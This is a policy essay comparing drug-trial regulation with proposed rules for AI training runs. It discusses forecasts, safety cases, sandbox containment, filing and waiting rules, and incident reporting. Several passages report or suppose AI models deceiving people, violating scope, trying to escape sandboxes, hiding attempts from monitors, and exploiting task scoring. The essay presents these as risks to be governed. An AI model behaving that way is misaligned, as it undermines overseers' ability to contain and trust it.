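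An expert group appointed by the British government recommended that, for drugs of this kind, companies should calculate the first dose by working up from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect, instead of down from the largest harmless one. It also recommended dosing one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. Even with the wrong calculation, that wait would probably have kept five of the men from ever receiving the drug.

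A safety factor protects against a hazard that the test has measured imprecisely. TeGenero's dose was 160 times lower than the human equivalent of the monkeys' dose, but this didn't help because the monkey test had not shown the hazard at all. A filing that uses results from small AI models as evidence that a large one is safe could have the same weakness.

### Whether smaller models can stand in for animals

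Smaller models are in one way better test subjects than rats, because a developer can build them with the same design and the same mixture of data as the large model. And one property of the large model does follow from the small ones quite reliably. As compute grows, the average prediction error (the loss) falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call these curves scaling laws, and a common form is

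loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute and the developer estimates the floor, a and b from small runs. Suppose that a developer measures C in units of 10²² FLOP and finds a floor of 1.60, an a of 0.80 and a b of 0.1. The smallest run, at 10²² FLOP, has a loss of 2.40, and a run at 10²⁴ has a loss of about 2.10. For a planned run of 10²⁶, C is 10,000, C^(−0.1) is about 0.40, and the forecast is 1.60 + 0.32 = 1.92. Forecasts like this can be very good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

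But a regulator wants to know what the model will be able to do, and can't read that directly from a loss of 1.92. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of server takes twenty steps, and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts (0.8²⁰). At 90 per cent per step it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent. The ability to break in therefore seems to arrive suddenly, even though each step improves gradually. A developer who tested small models only for complete break-ins would see almost nothing until late, but testing the separate steps would give some warning.

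Some abilities appear over a small increase in compute. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a comment on an early version of that policy, gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged in full over a fivefold increase. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change over a threefold increase or less. If so, results from a model a hundred times smaller than the planned one are weak evidence about its danger, even if they predict its loss well.

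Later stages of training weaken the link further. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that the industry set shared limits on capability, using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.92 gives a perplexity of about 6.8, as if the model were choosing among roughly seven equally likely next tokens. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their figures, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. So the loss, which is the quantity developers forecast best, leaves out much of what reinforcement learning adds.

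There is little good public evidence on how accurate developers' forecasts of their 2025 and 2026 models' abilities were, partly because they make such forecasts privately. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but InfoCom notes that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The figures are also results, so they don't show what anyone expected beforehand.

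On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI already had a model to test by then. Without a forecast filed before the run, outsiders can't tell whether the result surprised the company.

The sequel, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a clearer warning about behaviour. OpenAI held it back because of deception and scope violations, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor on both. The predecessor was less than a month old, so it was about as close an equivalent to a test animal as a developer could hope for, but its better behaviour did not carry over. OpenAI hopes to train further models from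 the same base model, which suggests that it blames the later training rather than the pre-training. A capability forecast from scaling laws would not have predicted the worse behaviour.

OpenAI has nonetheless used smaller runs in roughly the role of animal tests. Help Net Security reports that in August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This seems sensible, because a small run can expose a task that rewards cheating or a gap in a sandbox, and either finding is useful whatever the large model can do. Clean results are less informative, because a small model that fails to escape from a sandbox may lack the skill, much as the macaques lacked the cells.

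A regulator could therefore accept small-model results for some questions and refuse them for others. For capability, it might require a dated forecast with a range for each dangerous ability, such as "between 30 and 50 per cent of the hardest hacking tasks". Comparing forecasts with test results over several runs would give the regulator a record of the developer's accuracy. If a developer states 80 per cent ranges and the results fall outside them half the time, the regulator should give its forecasts less weight and require a wider margin for its next run. That margin would probably mean containment strong enough for a model well above the top of the forecast. The developer could also pause and test at checkpoints instead of relying on one forecast for the whole run, much as the expert group advised dosing one volunteer and waiting.

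### How a safety case for a training run is built

An IND reviewer gets the results, the plan and the sponsor's conclusion, and knows from long practice how they fit together. Nobody has comparable practice with training runs, so the developer may have to spell out each step of the reasoning, as a safety case does. Anthropic, following the UK's AI Safety Institute, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Anthropic adds that the conclusion should ideally be a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

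Most safety cases concern products, but the method also works for activities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, which is how established safety-critical industries use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes designing, training and fine-tuning a model among the things a developer should be able to justify, and Belfield wants a safety case for the training run itself.

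A safety case starts with a precise claim, such as "During this reinforcement learning run, the model will not cause serious harm to anyone outside the company." It then lists the ways the claim could be false. The model might break out of its sandbox, a thief might copy the weights, or an engineer might connect the training environment to a live system by mistake. For each of these, the safety case gives an argument against it, with evidence and the assumptions the argument depends on.

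Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This is the easiest to test, and the first to fail as models improve.
- **Control.** The model might be able to do harm, but the developer's measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could do harm despite those measures, but it will behave well.
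- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers, more capable than people, judge the system safe.

A training file for the models of late 2026 would have to rest mainly on control. The Hugging Face break-in makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's strongest systems are unable to cause harm. On trustworthiness, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concedes that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to act as people intend) to prevent harm during research. The company therefore depends on sandboxes and monitoring, and believes frontier models should train without live internet access.

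A control argument can be put in numbers. Suppose that the model will try to get past its sandbox 1,000 times during a run, that the sandbox stops 99 per cent of the attempts, and that monitors catch 90 per cent of the rest before they do damage. Then:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 expected escape.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an escaped model could do. The multiplication also assumes that attempts that beat the sandbox are as easy to spot as other attempts. If a model that can beat the sandbox is also good at hiding, and the monitors catch only half of those attempts, the figure rises to five.

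The individual percentages need evidence too. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a sandbox fails less than once in 100 attempts, a developer needs about 300 independent test attacks with no failures. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000. The test attacks must also be as good as those the trained model will make, and the developer has to estimate how good those will be before the model exists. OpenAI's partial answer, in the same November account, is to have teams of its strongest current models attack the system continuously. The forecast and the containment evidence therefore depend on each other, and a reviewer should probably read them together.

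Someone also has to decide how safe a training run must be. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI starts from the position that reinforcement learning must happen and that it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks the public would expect training to be allowed only if the company guarantees that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would tolerate some expected damage if it is bounded and the company can and does pay for it, but considers unbounded risk a different matter. Drug law gives sponsors a standard, "reasonably safe", and a large body of past decisions about what it means. A statute on training runs would need its own standard, since otherwise each developer would choose whichever one suited it.

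### What OpenAI proposed, and what its critics find missing

Belfield proposes that either independent assessors comment on the developer's case or third-party auditors carry out the assessment. Both could draw on standards that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are writing. He says little about how the developer should construct its case.

OpenAI wants companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical measures under alignment, containment and monitoring. To keep a model from learning bad habits, developers should check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and penalise attempts to exploit a task's scoring. Automated graders should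 not see the model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to please them and stop revealing its intentions there. For containment, staff should use checkpoints of the new model to attack the sandboxes, and should also attack every service the model could reach, even a stored copy of web pages. Developers should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.

The guidelines also cover the last row of the table. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, including the head of research for the run, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto it. In performance reviews, the managers responsible for the run should be held accountable for the safety case and any incident. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. thezvi adds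 that OpenAI asks staff to write dissents in advance, imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why.

A regulator could copy much of this directly into a filing template. A reviewer doesn't need a theory of machine minds to check whether the logs are tamper-proof and whether the pause works. The main gap is in scope. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and leave out internal and external deployment. A filing that followed them exactly would also contain little about the risk of weights being stolen during pre-training, which was the best reason for filing early.

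thezvi, who calls the list good and wants OpenAI to carry it out, doesn't think that all of it together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is about enumeration. A safety case covers the dangers that its authors thought of, and OpenAI's request for a complete account of the remaining risks doesn't give anyone a way to know that the account is complete. TeGenero's file would have looked thorough too. thezvi also wants a failed or abandoned attempt to count as an incident. That change would matter for a filing, because otherwise a developer could truthfully report a clean record for a model that had tried to escape and met a locked door.

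OpenAI concedes part of the objection, saying that cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An engineer who certifies an aircraft, by contrast, knows most of the ways aircraft fail. *Certified Safe* names the same two obstacles to its own scheme: writing a specific and complete list of requirements, and devising reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one.

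Requiring a developer to write down its assumptions is still useful, because a reviewer can then challenge them and a regulator can at least refuse a filing with an obvious gap. But a well-written case for a dangerous run may look just like one for a safe run, so the reviewer should probably give more weight to test results and working safeguards than to the quality of the prose.

Another criticism is that every manager with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI, whereas an IND goes to an outside agency and an ethics board, neither of which gains anything if the trial goes ahead. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, one of them a former co-leader of its safety cases programme, made a similar point in October 2026. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that staff who work on these risks depend on close and open collaboration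 with outside experts. OpenAI said that it had dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information and not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

### Trade secrets

A useful training file would include information valuable to rivals, such as the size of the run, the training methods, the forecast, and a description of the defences. Drug sponsors have the same worry, so the FDA keeps their files closed. Under the rules in the eCFR, it doesn't even disclose that an IND exists unless that is already public. Sponsors are also protected by patents, since they have usually patented the molecule before filing. AI developers rely much more on secrecy, and a leaked account of the defences around a model's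 weights would help thieves as well as competitors. The regulator would therefore need good security of its own, as *Certified Safe* recommends.

A drug sponsor may also refer to information that another company has already given to the FDA, if that company authorises it in writing. This lets an ingredient supplier show its process to the agency without showing it to the sponsor. The arrangement would transfer well to AI training runs. A datacentre operator could file one confidential description of its security, and every developer that rents chips there could cite it.

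Keeping the filings completely secret would prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes that a small agency misses. Some companies already publish general accounts of how they manage risk. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, deals mainly with models already deployed, so it contains little about a run that is about to start. A regulator could publish a short summary of each training file, with the date, the rough size of the run, the dangerous abilities that the developer expects and the names of those responsible, and keep the methods and defences confidential.

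## Notice, waiting period or permit: what happens after filing

After a company files, it may hear nothing for weeks. The regulator may be satisfied, still reading or short of staff, and the company usually can't tell which. Filing rules differ mainly in what the company can do while it waits. Under a notice rule, it can go ahead as soon as it has filed. Under default approval, it can go ahead once a deadline passes without an objection. Under a permit rule, it has to wait for approval, however long that takes.

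### The thirty-day clock

Under section 312.40 of the FDA's regulations, an IND takes effect by default thirty days after the agency receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold first. The FDA may also clear the trial before then.

A sponsor normally goes through this wait once. If the company with the blood-pressure pill later wants to run another study, section 312.30 lets it begin as soon as it has sent the new protocol to the FDA and an ethics board has approved that protocol. The same applies when the company changes an existing study in a way that affects safety, for example by raising the dose or dropping a blood test. Doctors who see an immediate danger to the volunteers can change the protocol first and tell the FDA afterwards.

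An AI rule copied from these sections would put the waiting period before pre-training, when the model can do least, and let the developer connect the model to live tools on the day it filed the amendment. A regulator could instead require a new waiting period for a few listed changes, such as first connecting the model to live tools. The list would have to be short, because with a thirty-day wait for each change, a developer that changed its reinforcement learning setup six times would wait 180 days.

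Drug law requires a permit in one situation that resembles AI training. Some trials test emergency treatments on people who can't consent, such as patients who arrive unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Section 312.20 requires a separate IND for these trials, and they can't start until the FDA authorises them in writing, though it must still answer within thirty days. Letting other trials start by default after thirty days is tolerable partly because the volunteers consent. A training run has no volunteers, so the emergency rule may be the better precedent for any stage of training at which a model could reach outside systems.

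A system of default approval also relies on the reviewer to act in time. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, new drugs could still be marketed after sixty days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit it, which restarted the sixty days. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass, and the drug would have been approved by default.

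Some people who depend on default approval don't trust it. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* reports on a roundtable of drug companies, hospitals and regulators in March 2026. Congress created the foundation to support the FDA, and the biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the meeting. The FDA confirms in writing that some trials may proceed and lets others start by not replying. Companies told the roundtable that when no letter comes, they have to justify its absence to investors, and some trial sites refuse to begin. Their caution has some basis, because the FDA has occasionally sent comments after the thirty days. The participants wanted a written answer in every case. In AI, a datacentre operator or an insurer might likewise insist on a letter before a run, and developers would then need written approval even where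 the rules let them start without it.

### Australia's notification scheme

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, the sponsor tells the drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, that it intends to test an unapproved product, and the agency assesses no data at that point. A human research ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics instead. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, the agency can rely on commercial committees that have enough staff to do this well. Australia also has an approval route, which it requires for some of the riskiest biological treatments.

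Companies like the scheme. The number of phase 1 cancer trials started in Australia rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and small North American companies sponsored most of them. But companies are also attracted by more centralised ethics review and faster enrolment. The figures reflect where companies choose to run trials and are little evidence of how the volunteers fared.

China also has a lighter route alongside its full IND. A hospital can start a trial led by its own doctors once a local ethics committee approves it and the hospital makes a simple filing with the health ministry. A company can later use the results in a full application to the drug regulator, so it gets human data before starting the slower process.

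AI training has no ethics committee that a government could ask to do the review. The nearest candidates are probably the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every frontier company to give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access", and Anthropic plans to provide desks, badges and laptops. These evaluators would monitor safety practices, whereas an Australian ethics committee can refuse to let a trial begin. A notice rule for AI would therefore be weaker than Australia's unless the law gave someone outside the company the power to refuse a training run.

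### The FDA's faster route

The FDA now wants to match some of Australia's speed in starting trials. On 22 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced Operation TrialBlazer, a group of measures meant to bring trials back from abroad. They include a web guide and a call centre for phase 1 sponsors, and advice on the minimum manufacturing data a first trial needs (Eglovitch, 2026, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*). The FDA also drafted guidance on using computer models to find the smallest dose likely to have a biological effect. After the TGN1412 trial, the British experts wanted companies to start at that dose.

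The laboratory and animal studies behind an IND typically take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The pilot that Mikhail described would let the FDA start its review before the thirty-day clock begins. A sponsor would send its animal results first, then its manufacturing data and finally its protocol, and the FDA would comment on each part as it arrived. The thirty days would begin only when the protocol arrived. Reviewers would have had months to object by then, so the lack of an objection would be stronger evidence than it is now that they saw no reason to stop the trial.

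In the pilot, the outside research institution that checks the sponsor's data may also run the trial site, and so may earn money if the trial goes ahead. This would save time, but it gives the institution a reason to be lenient. Developers who pay outside firms to assess their training plans would create the same problem.

The FDA has also proposed an optional notification route, like Australia's, for phase 1 trials of drugs that earlier data cover fairly well. The roundtable supported it and suggested a fourteen-day review for other low-risk trials. The roundtable sketched a grid that sets the depth of review by how well researchers understand the drug and how ill the patients are. A participant could reasonably accept more uncertainty about a drug if the alternative is death from an untreatable disease.

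A training regulator could offer a similar fast route to a developer that repeats a familiar method at a familiar scale, but it would be hard to decide what counts as familiar. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, though it would have looked like a good candidate. A fast route for AI should probably depend more on what the model can access during training than on how closely it resembles the previous model.

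### Telling a government about a training run

The United States briefly had a notice rule for AI training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training or planning to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations had to report this to the Commerce Department, along with their red-team test results and the steps they took to protect the training process and the finished weights. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

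The duty covered planned runs, so the government could in principle have learned of a run before it began. But the order set no waiting period and didn't require government approval. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. A president can impose a filing duty quickly by executive order, but the next president can remove it just as quickly. President Trump scrapped this order on his first day back in office, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*.

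Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model that passes the threshold. The two weeks can start before training does, because developers allocate their chips in advance and many should know by then that their model will pass. In the notice, a developer may argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. Training may continue throughout. If the Commission never replies, the developer's other duties under the Act still apply.

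The usefulness of a notice rule depends mainly on what the government does after it receives the notice. Officials who know that a run is coming can ask about security, send testers or warn another agency. If they have no staff to read the notice or no power to act on it, the filing only creates a record, which might still help investigators after an accident.

### Deadlines for models about to be released

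Two American measures of 2026 give the government a limited time to examine a model. Both apply shortly before release and leave training alone.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, and again after substantial modifications. The agency would look for abilities that could help someone mount serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have thirty days to do this and could take thirty more. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

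Like an IND, the bill sets a time limit for review and lets the applicant proceed if the government does not object in time. But developers would not have to provide information about training until they were ready to deploy. Unless the Commerce Department's regulations counted internal use as deployment, a company could train a model and let its staff use it before the NSA reviewed it. Proceeding by default is also riskier than in a drug trial. A phase 1 trial that starts by default gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers, and doctors can stop it, whereas a developer that published a model's weights could never get them back.

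The other measure is voluntary. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), it told several agencies to design a framework under which developers can submit a model for evaluation. If a classified test shows that the model has advanced hacking abilities, the developer gives the government access for up to thirty days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This period therefore comes before the first outside users get the model, as well as before public release.

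The length of the window was a political compromise. TAG24 reports that an earlier draft allowed ninety days and that technology companies wanted fourteen. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory, whereas the final order expressly rules out licensing and preclearance. In August, an official told CBS News that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government still hadn't published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

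### A permit to train

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* probably contains the most complete design for a training permit. It describes a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, with a checkpoint at the end of each stage of a model's development.

The process starts while the developer is still planning, when its engineers talk informally with the agency about which features they will be able to show to be safe. The developer then reports how much computation it expects to use, and most small projects leave the process at that point. The agency can keep a small project under review if its design is unusual.

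For a large run, the agency then appoints a board of its own officials and independent experts. The board decides how closely to involve itself based on the company's experience and how new the design is. In its application for the Training Authorization, the developer must predict the model's test scores at successive checkpoints and give a range for each prediction. The developer's safety measures must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one predicted. The agency could certify secure datacentres in advance.

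The board examines the predictions most closely and will probably reject the application if it can't follow the reasoning behind them. Training begins only after the agency grants the authorisation.

Salvador expects the procedure to reward honest forecasts, because a developer that overestimates its model's abilities pays for safeguards it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a pause later. However, a developer could make the range around each prediction so wide that no result would count as a surprise. The agency could prevent this by basing the required safeguards on the top of the range, so that a vaguer prediction would mean paying for more safeguards.

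While the model trains, the agency inspects the work and settles the requirements for release with the developer. Salvador models this step on aviation, where such requirements are very exact. A twin-engine airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet after take-off. Unusual aircraft get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. If a model learned during training to browse the web by itself, the agency might add a condition that it obey the files that list which pages on a website automated visitors should avoid. After training, the developer runs the agreed tests, and the agency checks the results and issues a document stating how the developer may deploy the model. Some safety duties continue after release.

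Salvador allows that a first version might cover only release, with the training permit added once models become more attractive to thieves. Models have improved so much since he wrote in 2024 that they may already meet this condition.

California nearly regulated the start of training in 2024, though without requiring a permit. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have applied before a developer began to train a covered model. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's attorney general. It could then have started training without government approval of the protocol or a waiting period, though the attorney general could have sued afterwards. Legislators had removed a provision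 from an earlier version that would have set up a state office to receive developers' certifications. Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that he now wants independently verified federal safety standards.

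The same survey describes a much stronger bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* calls it the Ban Superintelligence Act and names Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as another backer. The article reports that after the pause, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would license laboratories and authorise advanced development, under criteria that its secretary could keep updating. The worst offenders could go to prison for twenty years, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten.

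This bill would apply directly to training, and government inaction would hurt developers more under it than under any other proposal. If Congress took years to set up the agency, or a president left the secretary's post empty, the pause would continue. Some supporters might welcome that. The definition of superintelligence also needs work. One of its criteria is the ability to speed up AI research, and companies already use models to write much of the code for that research. Read alone, the criterion could cover models now on sale.

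The prospects of all these bills are uncertain. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican president can veto them.

### What happens if the regulator says nothing

The table compares the rules. The last column doesn't apply to the two drug schemes because they cover the first human dose.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | If the government doesn't respond | Does it reach training? |
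|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's notification scheme | In force | The trial goes ahead once the ethics committee and the trial site agree | – |
| IND | In force | The trial may start after 30 days | – |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | Training continues | Yes, by notice |
| EU AI Act | In force | Training continues | Yes, by notice |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Training may start once the precautions are in place | Yes, by duties without approval |
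| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | The developer may release the model | No |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | The developer may release the model after 30 or 60 days | No |
| *Certified Safe* | Academic proposal | The developer waits | Yes, by permit |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Bill | The developer waits | Yes, by a pause and then permits |

No rule in force lets a training run start by default if the government doesn't object by a deadline, although the IND most obviously suggests that design. American legislators have copied the IND's deadline but applied it to model release, and proposals that cover training either set no deadline for the government or don't require it to respond.

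### Delay, staff and mistakes

A wait is most expensive when it leaves chips idle. At the price of two dollars an hour assumed for the earlier 10²⁶ run, thirty idle days would cost

100,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = $144 million,

slightly more than the run itself. A developer could avoid most of this by filing a month before the chips became free or by giving them other work. A fixed wait should therefore be fairly cheap, as long as the regulator keeps to it. An open-ended permit is harder to plan around, because the developer doesn't know when to reserve the chips. For release, even a fixed wait could matter more. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of launching its predecessor, and at that pace a sixty-day review could last longer than a model remains its maker's best.

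The designs also need very different numbers of staff. Suppose eight companies each start two large runs a year, which makes 16 filings. If an official spends a week on each notice, one person could handle them all. Under default approval, if ten reviewers spend a month on each filing, the regulator needs 160 months of work a year, or about 13 full-time staff. But if four filings arrive together, it needs 40 reviewers that month or it will miss deadlines. Under a scheme like Salvador's, ten people might stay with each model for nine months, from the application to the final tests, which makes 1,440 months of work, or 120 staff. These figures are assumptions, but the ratios between them are probably about right.

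Staff shortages lead to different mistakes under each rule. Suppose a regulator receives 40 filings, four of them for dangerous runs that a perfect reviewer would refuse. It reviews 30 in time, including three of the dangerous ones, and leaves ten unread, including the fourth. It catches half of the dangerous runs it reviews and never refuses a safe one.

- Under notice, all four dangerous runs start.
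- Under default approval, the unread one starts, along with 1.5 on average that the reviewers missed, which makes 2.5.
- Under a permit, only the 1.5 that the reviewers missed start, but nine safe runs wait in the queue.

In this example, the permit stops one additional dangerous run but causes nine delays. If the regulator finished every review on time, default approval and a permit would give the same result, and only catching more of the dangerous runs would improve it. A legislature may therefore gain more by paying for good reviewers than by arguing for months about the default rule.

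Budgets can also shrink after the law has passed. The Reagan-Udall Foundation notes concerns about the FDA's loss of roughly 20 per cent of its workforce. Under default approval, cuts like these let more filings through unread, and applicants have little reason to complain. If a permit is required, the cuts lengthen the queue instead, so applicants do complain. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of marketing applications since 1992, largely because they wanted faster decisions. To shorten waits, China increased the number of its drug reviewers from 200 in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024.

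Review can itself introduce mistakes. A participant at the foundation's roundtable described a children's trial in which the FDA insisted on a higher starting dose than the sponsor had proposed, so that every child might benefit. Children in the second and third groups developed reversible side effects, and the FDA then held the programme for nearly a year. This is one company's account, but the same could happen with AI. A regulator that can rewrite a training plan will sometimes make it worse, and it may know less about the system than the applicant does.

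### The Cato Institute's objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that the United States already has a bad "FDA for AI" in practice. Its main evidence is what happened when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models after the June order. The White House used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable came back weeks later with tighter limits. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence without a report from experts, and nobody outside knows what made the model too dangerous or safe again.

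Cato dislikes FDA-style approval and fears that any agency with a veto over AI will punish companies its political leaders dislike. Its analyst Juan Londoño told The Register, as Tom's Hardware reports, that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company has sued. Yet Cato argues that the present arrangement is worse than the FDA, which at least follows an established process, has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and answers to Congress. Cato asks Congress for a statute with clear limits.

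The White House used export controls, which exist apart from the June order, so it could have done the same without the order. The episode is therefore weak evidence that voluntary testing amounts to a licence, and better evidence that a developer can't rely on the word "voluntary" when the government has other powers over it. Conner also calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing, and the framework is unpublished, which supports Cato's complaint about secrecy.

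People who want a stronger rule draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, told reporters that the order was a good step but that the government must be able "to block the release" of models that threaten national security, according to TAG24. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He told New Jersey 101.5 that his bill "isn’t about stopping AI".

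His bill would meet part of Cato's objection. The government would have a deadline, so a company out of favour could release its model if officials tried to stall. The bill would do less to prevent political misuse within the deadline, because the NSA would still base its recommendations on classified tests that outsiders can't check. Trade secrets also limit what outsiders can check at the FDA, but the agency must give the sponsor a written explanation when it puts a trial on hold. An AI statute could require the same and have a security-cleared judge hear appeals, without making the government publish the tests.

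## What can be measured and reported while a run is under way

The FDA learns of most problems in a clinical trial from the sponsor, because it does not watch trials as they happen. Doctors see the volunteers and report to the sponsor, which must by law pass on problems to the agency. A regulator of training runs would depend on the developer in much the same way, so it could act only on what the developer can measure and has a duty to report.

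### What the sponsor must tell the FDA

Section 312.32 of the regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires a sponsor to report any reaction that is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator's brochure doesn't list it, or lists only a milder form. If the brochure for the blood-pressure pill lists only raised liver enzymes and a volunteer's liver tissue dies, the reaction is unexpected and the sponsor must report it.

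Cause is harder to judge. A single case can be enough to report if the illness is rare and drugs are a well-known cause of it, as with some liver injuries. But people with high blood pressure have heart attacks even without the drug, so the sponsor has to compare groups, and reports heart attacks only if the treated patients have more of them.

The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report a qualifying event to the FDA and every doctor testing the drug, or 7 days if an unexpected reaction kills someone or puts them at immediate risk of death. The 7 days start when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15 days start when it decides that the event qualifies. A sponsor could deliberate for a month and still report on time, although the regulations require it to investigate promptly. The FDA's summary, *IND application reporting safety reports*, counts the 15 days from first receipt,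 which would rule out such a delay.

A sponsor must also report animal or laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no one has been hurt. It doesn't have to admit that the drug caused a problem when reporting it, which removes one reason for keeping quiet. Section 312.33 adds a yearly report, due within 60 days of the IND's anniversary, on each study's progress, the most frequent and most serious side effects, and the plan for the coming year.

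### Looking at the data five times

In many trials neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug. Ten deaths among two thousand patients mean little until someone, usually a data monitoring committee, checks how many of the ten took the drug. Hall Render's *Data monitoring committees in clinical trials* (2024) describes the committee as a team of experts who regularly review the results and recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor convenes the committee, but its members work independently (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). The FDA requires one only for emergency trials on people who can't consent, the same trials that need written permission to start. Sponsors of other large trials often appoint one anyway.

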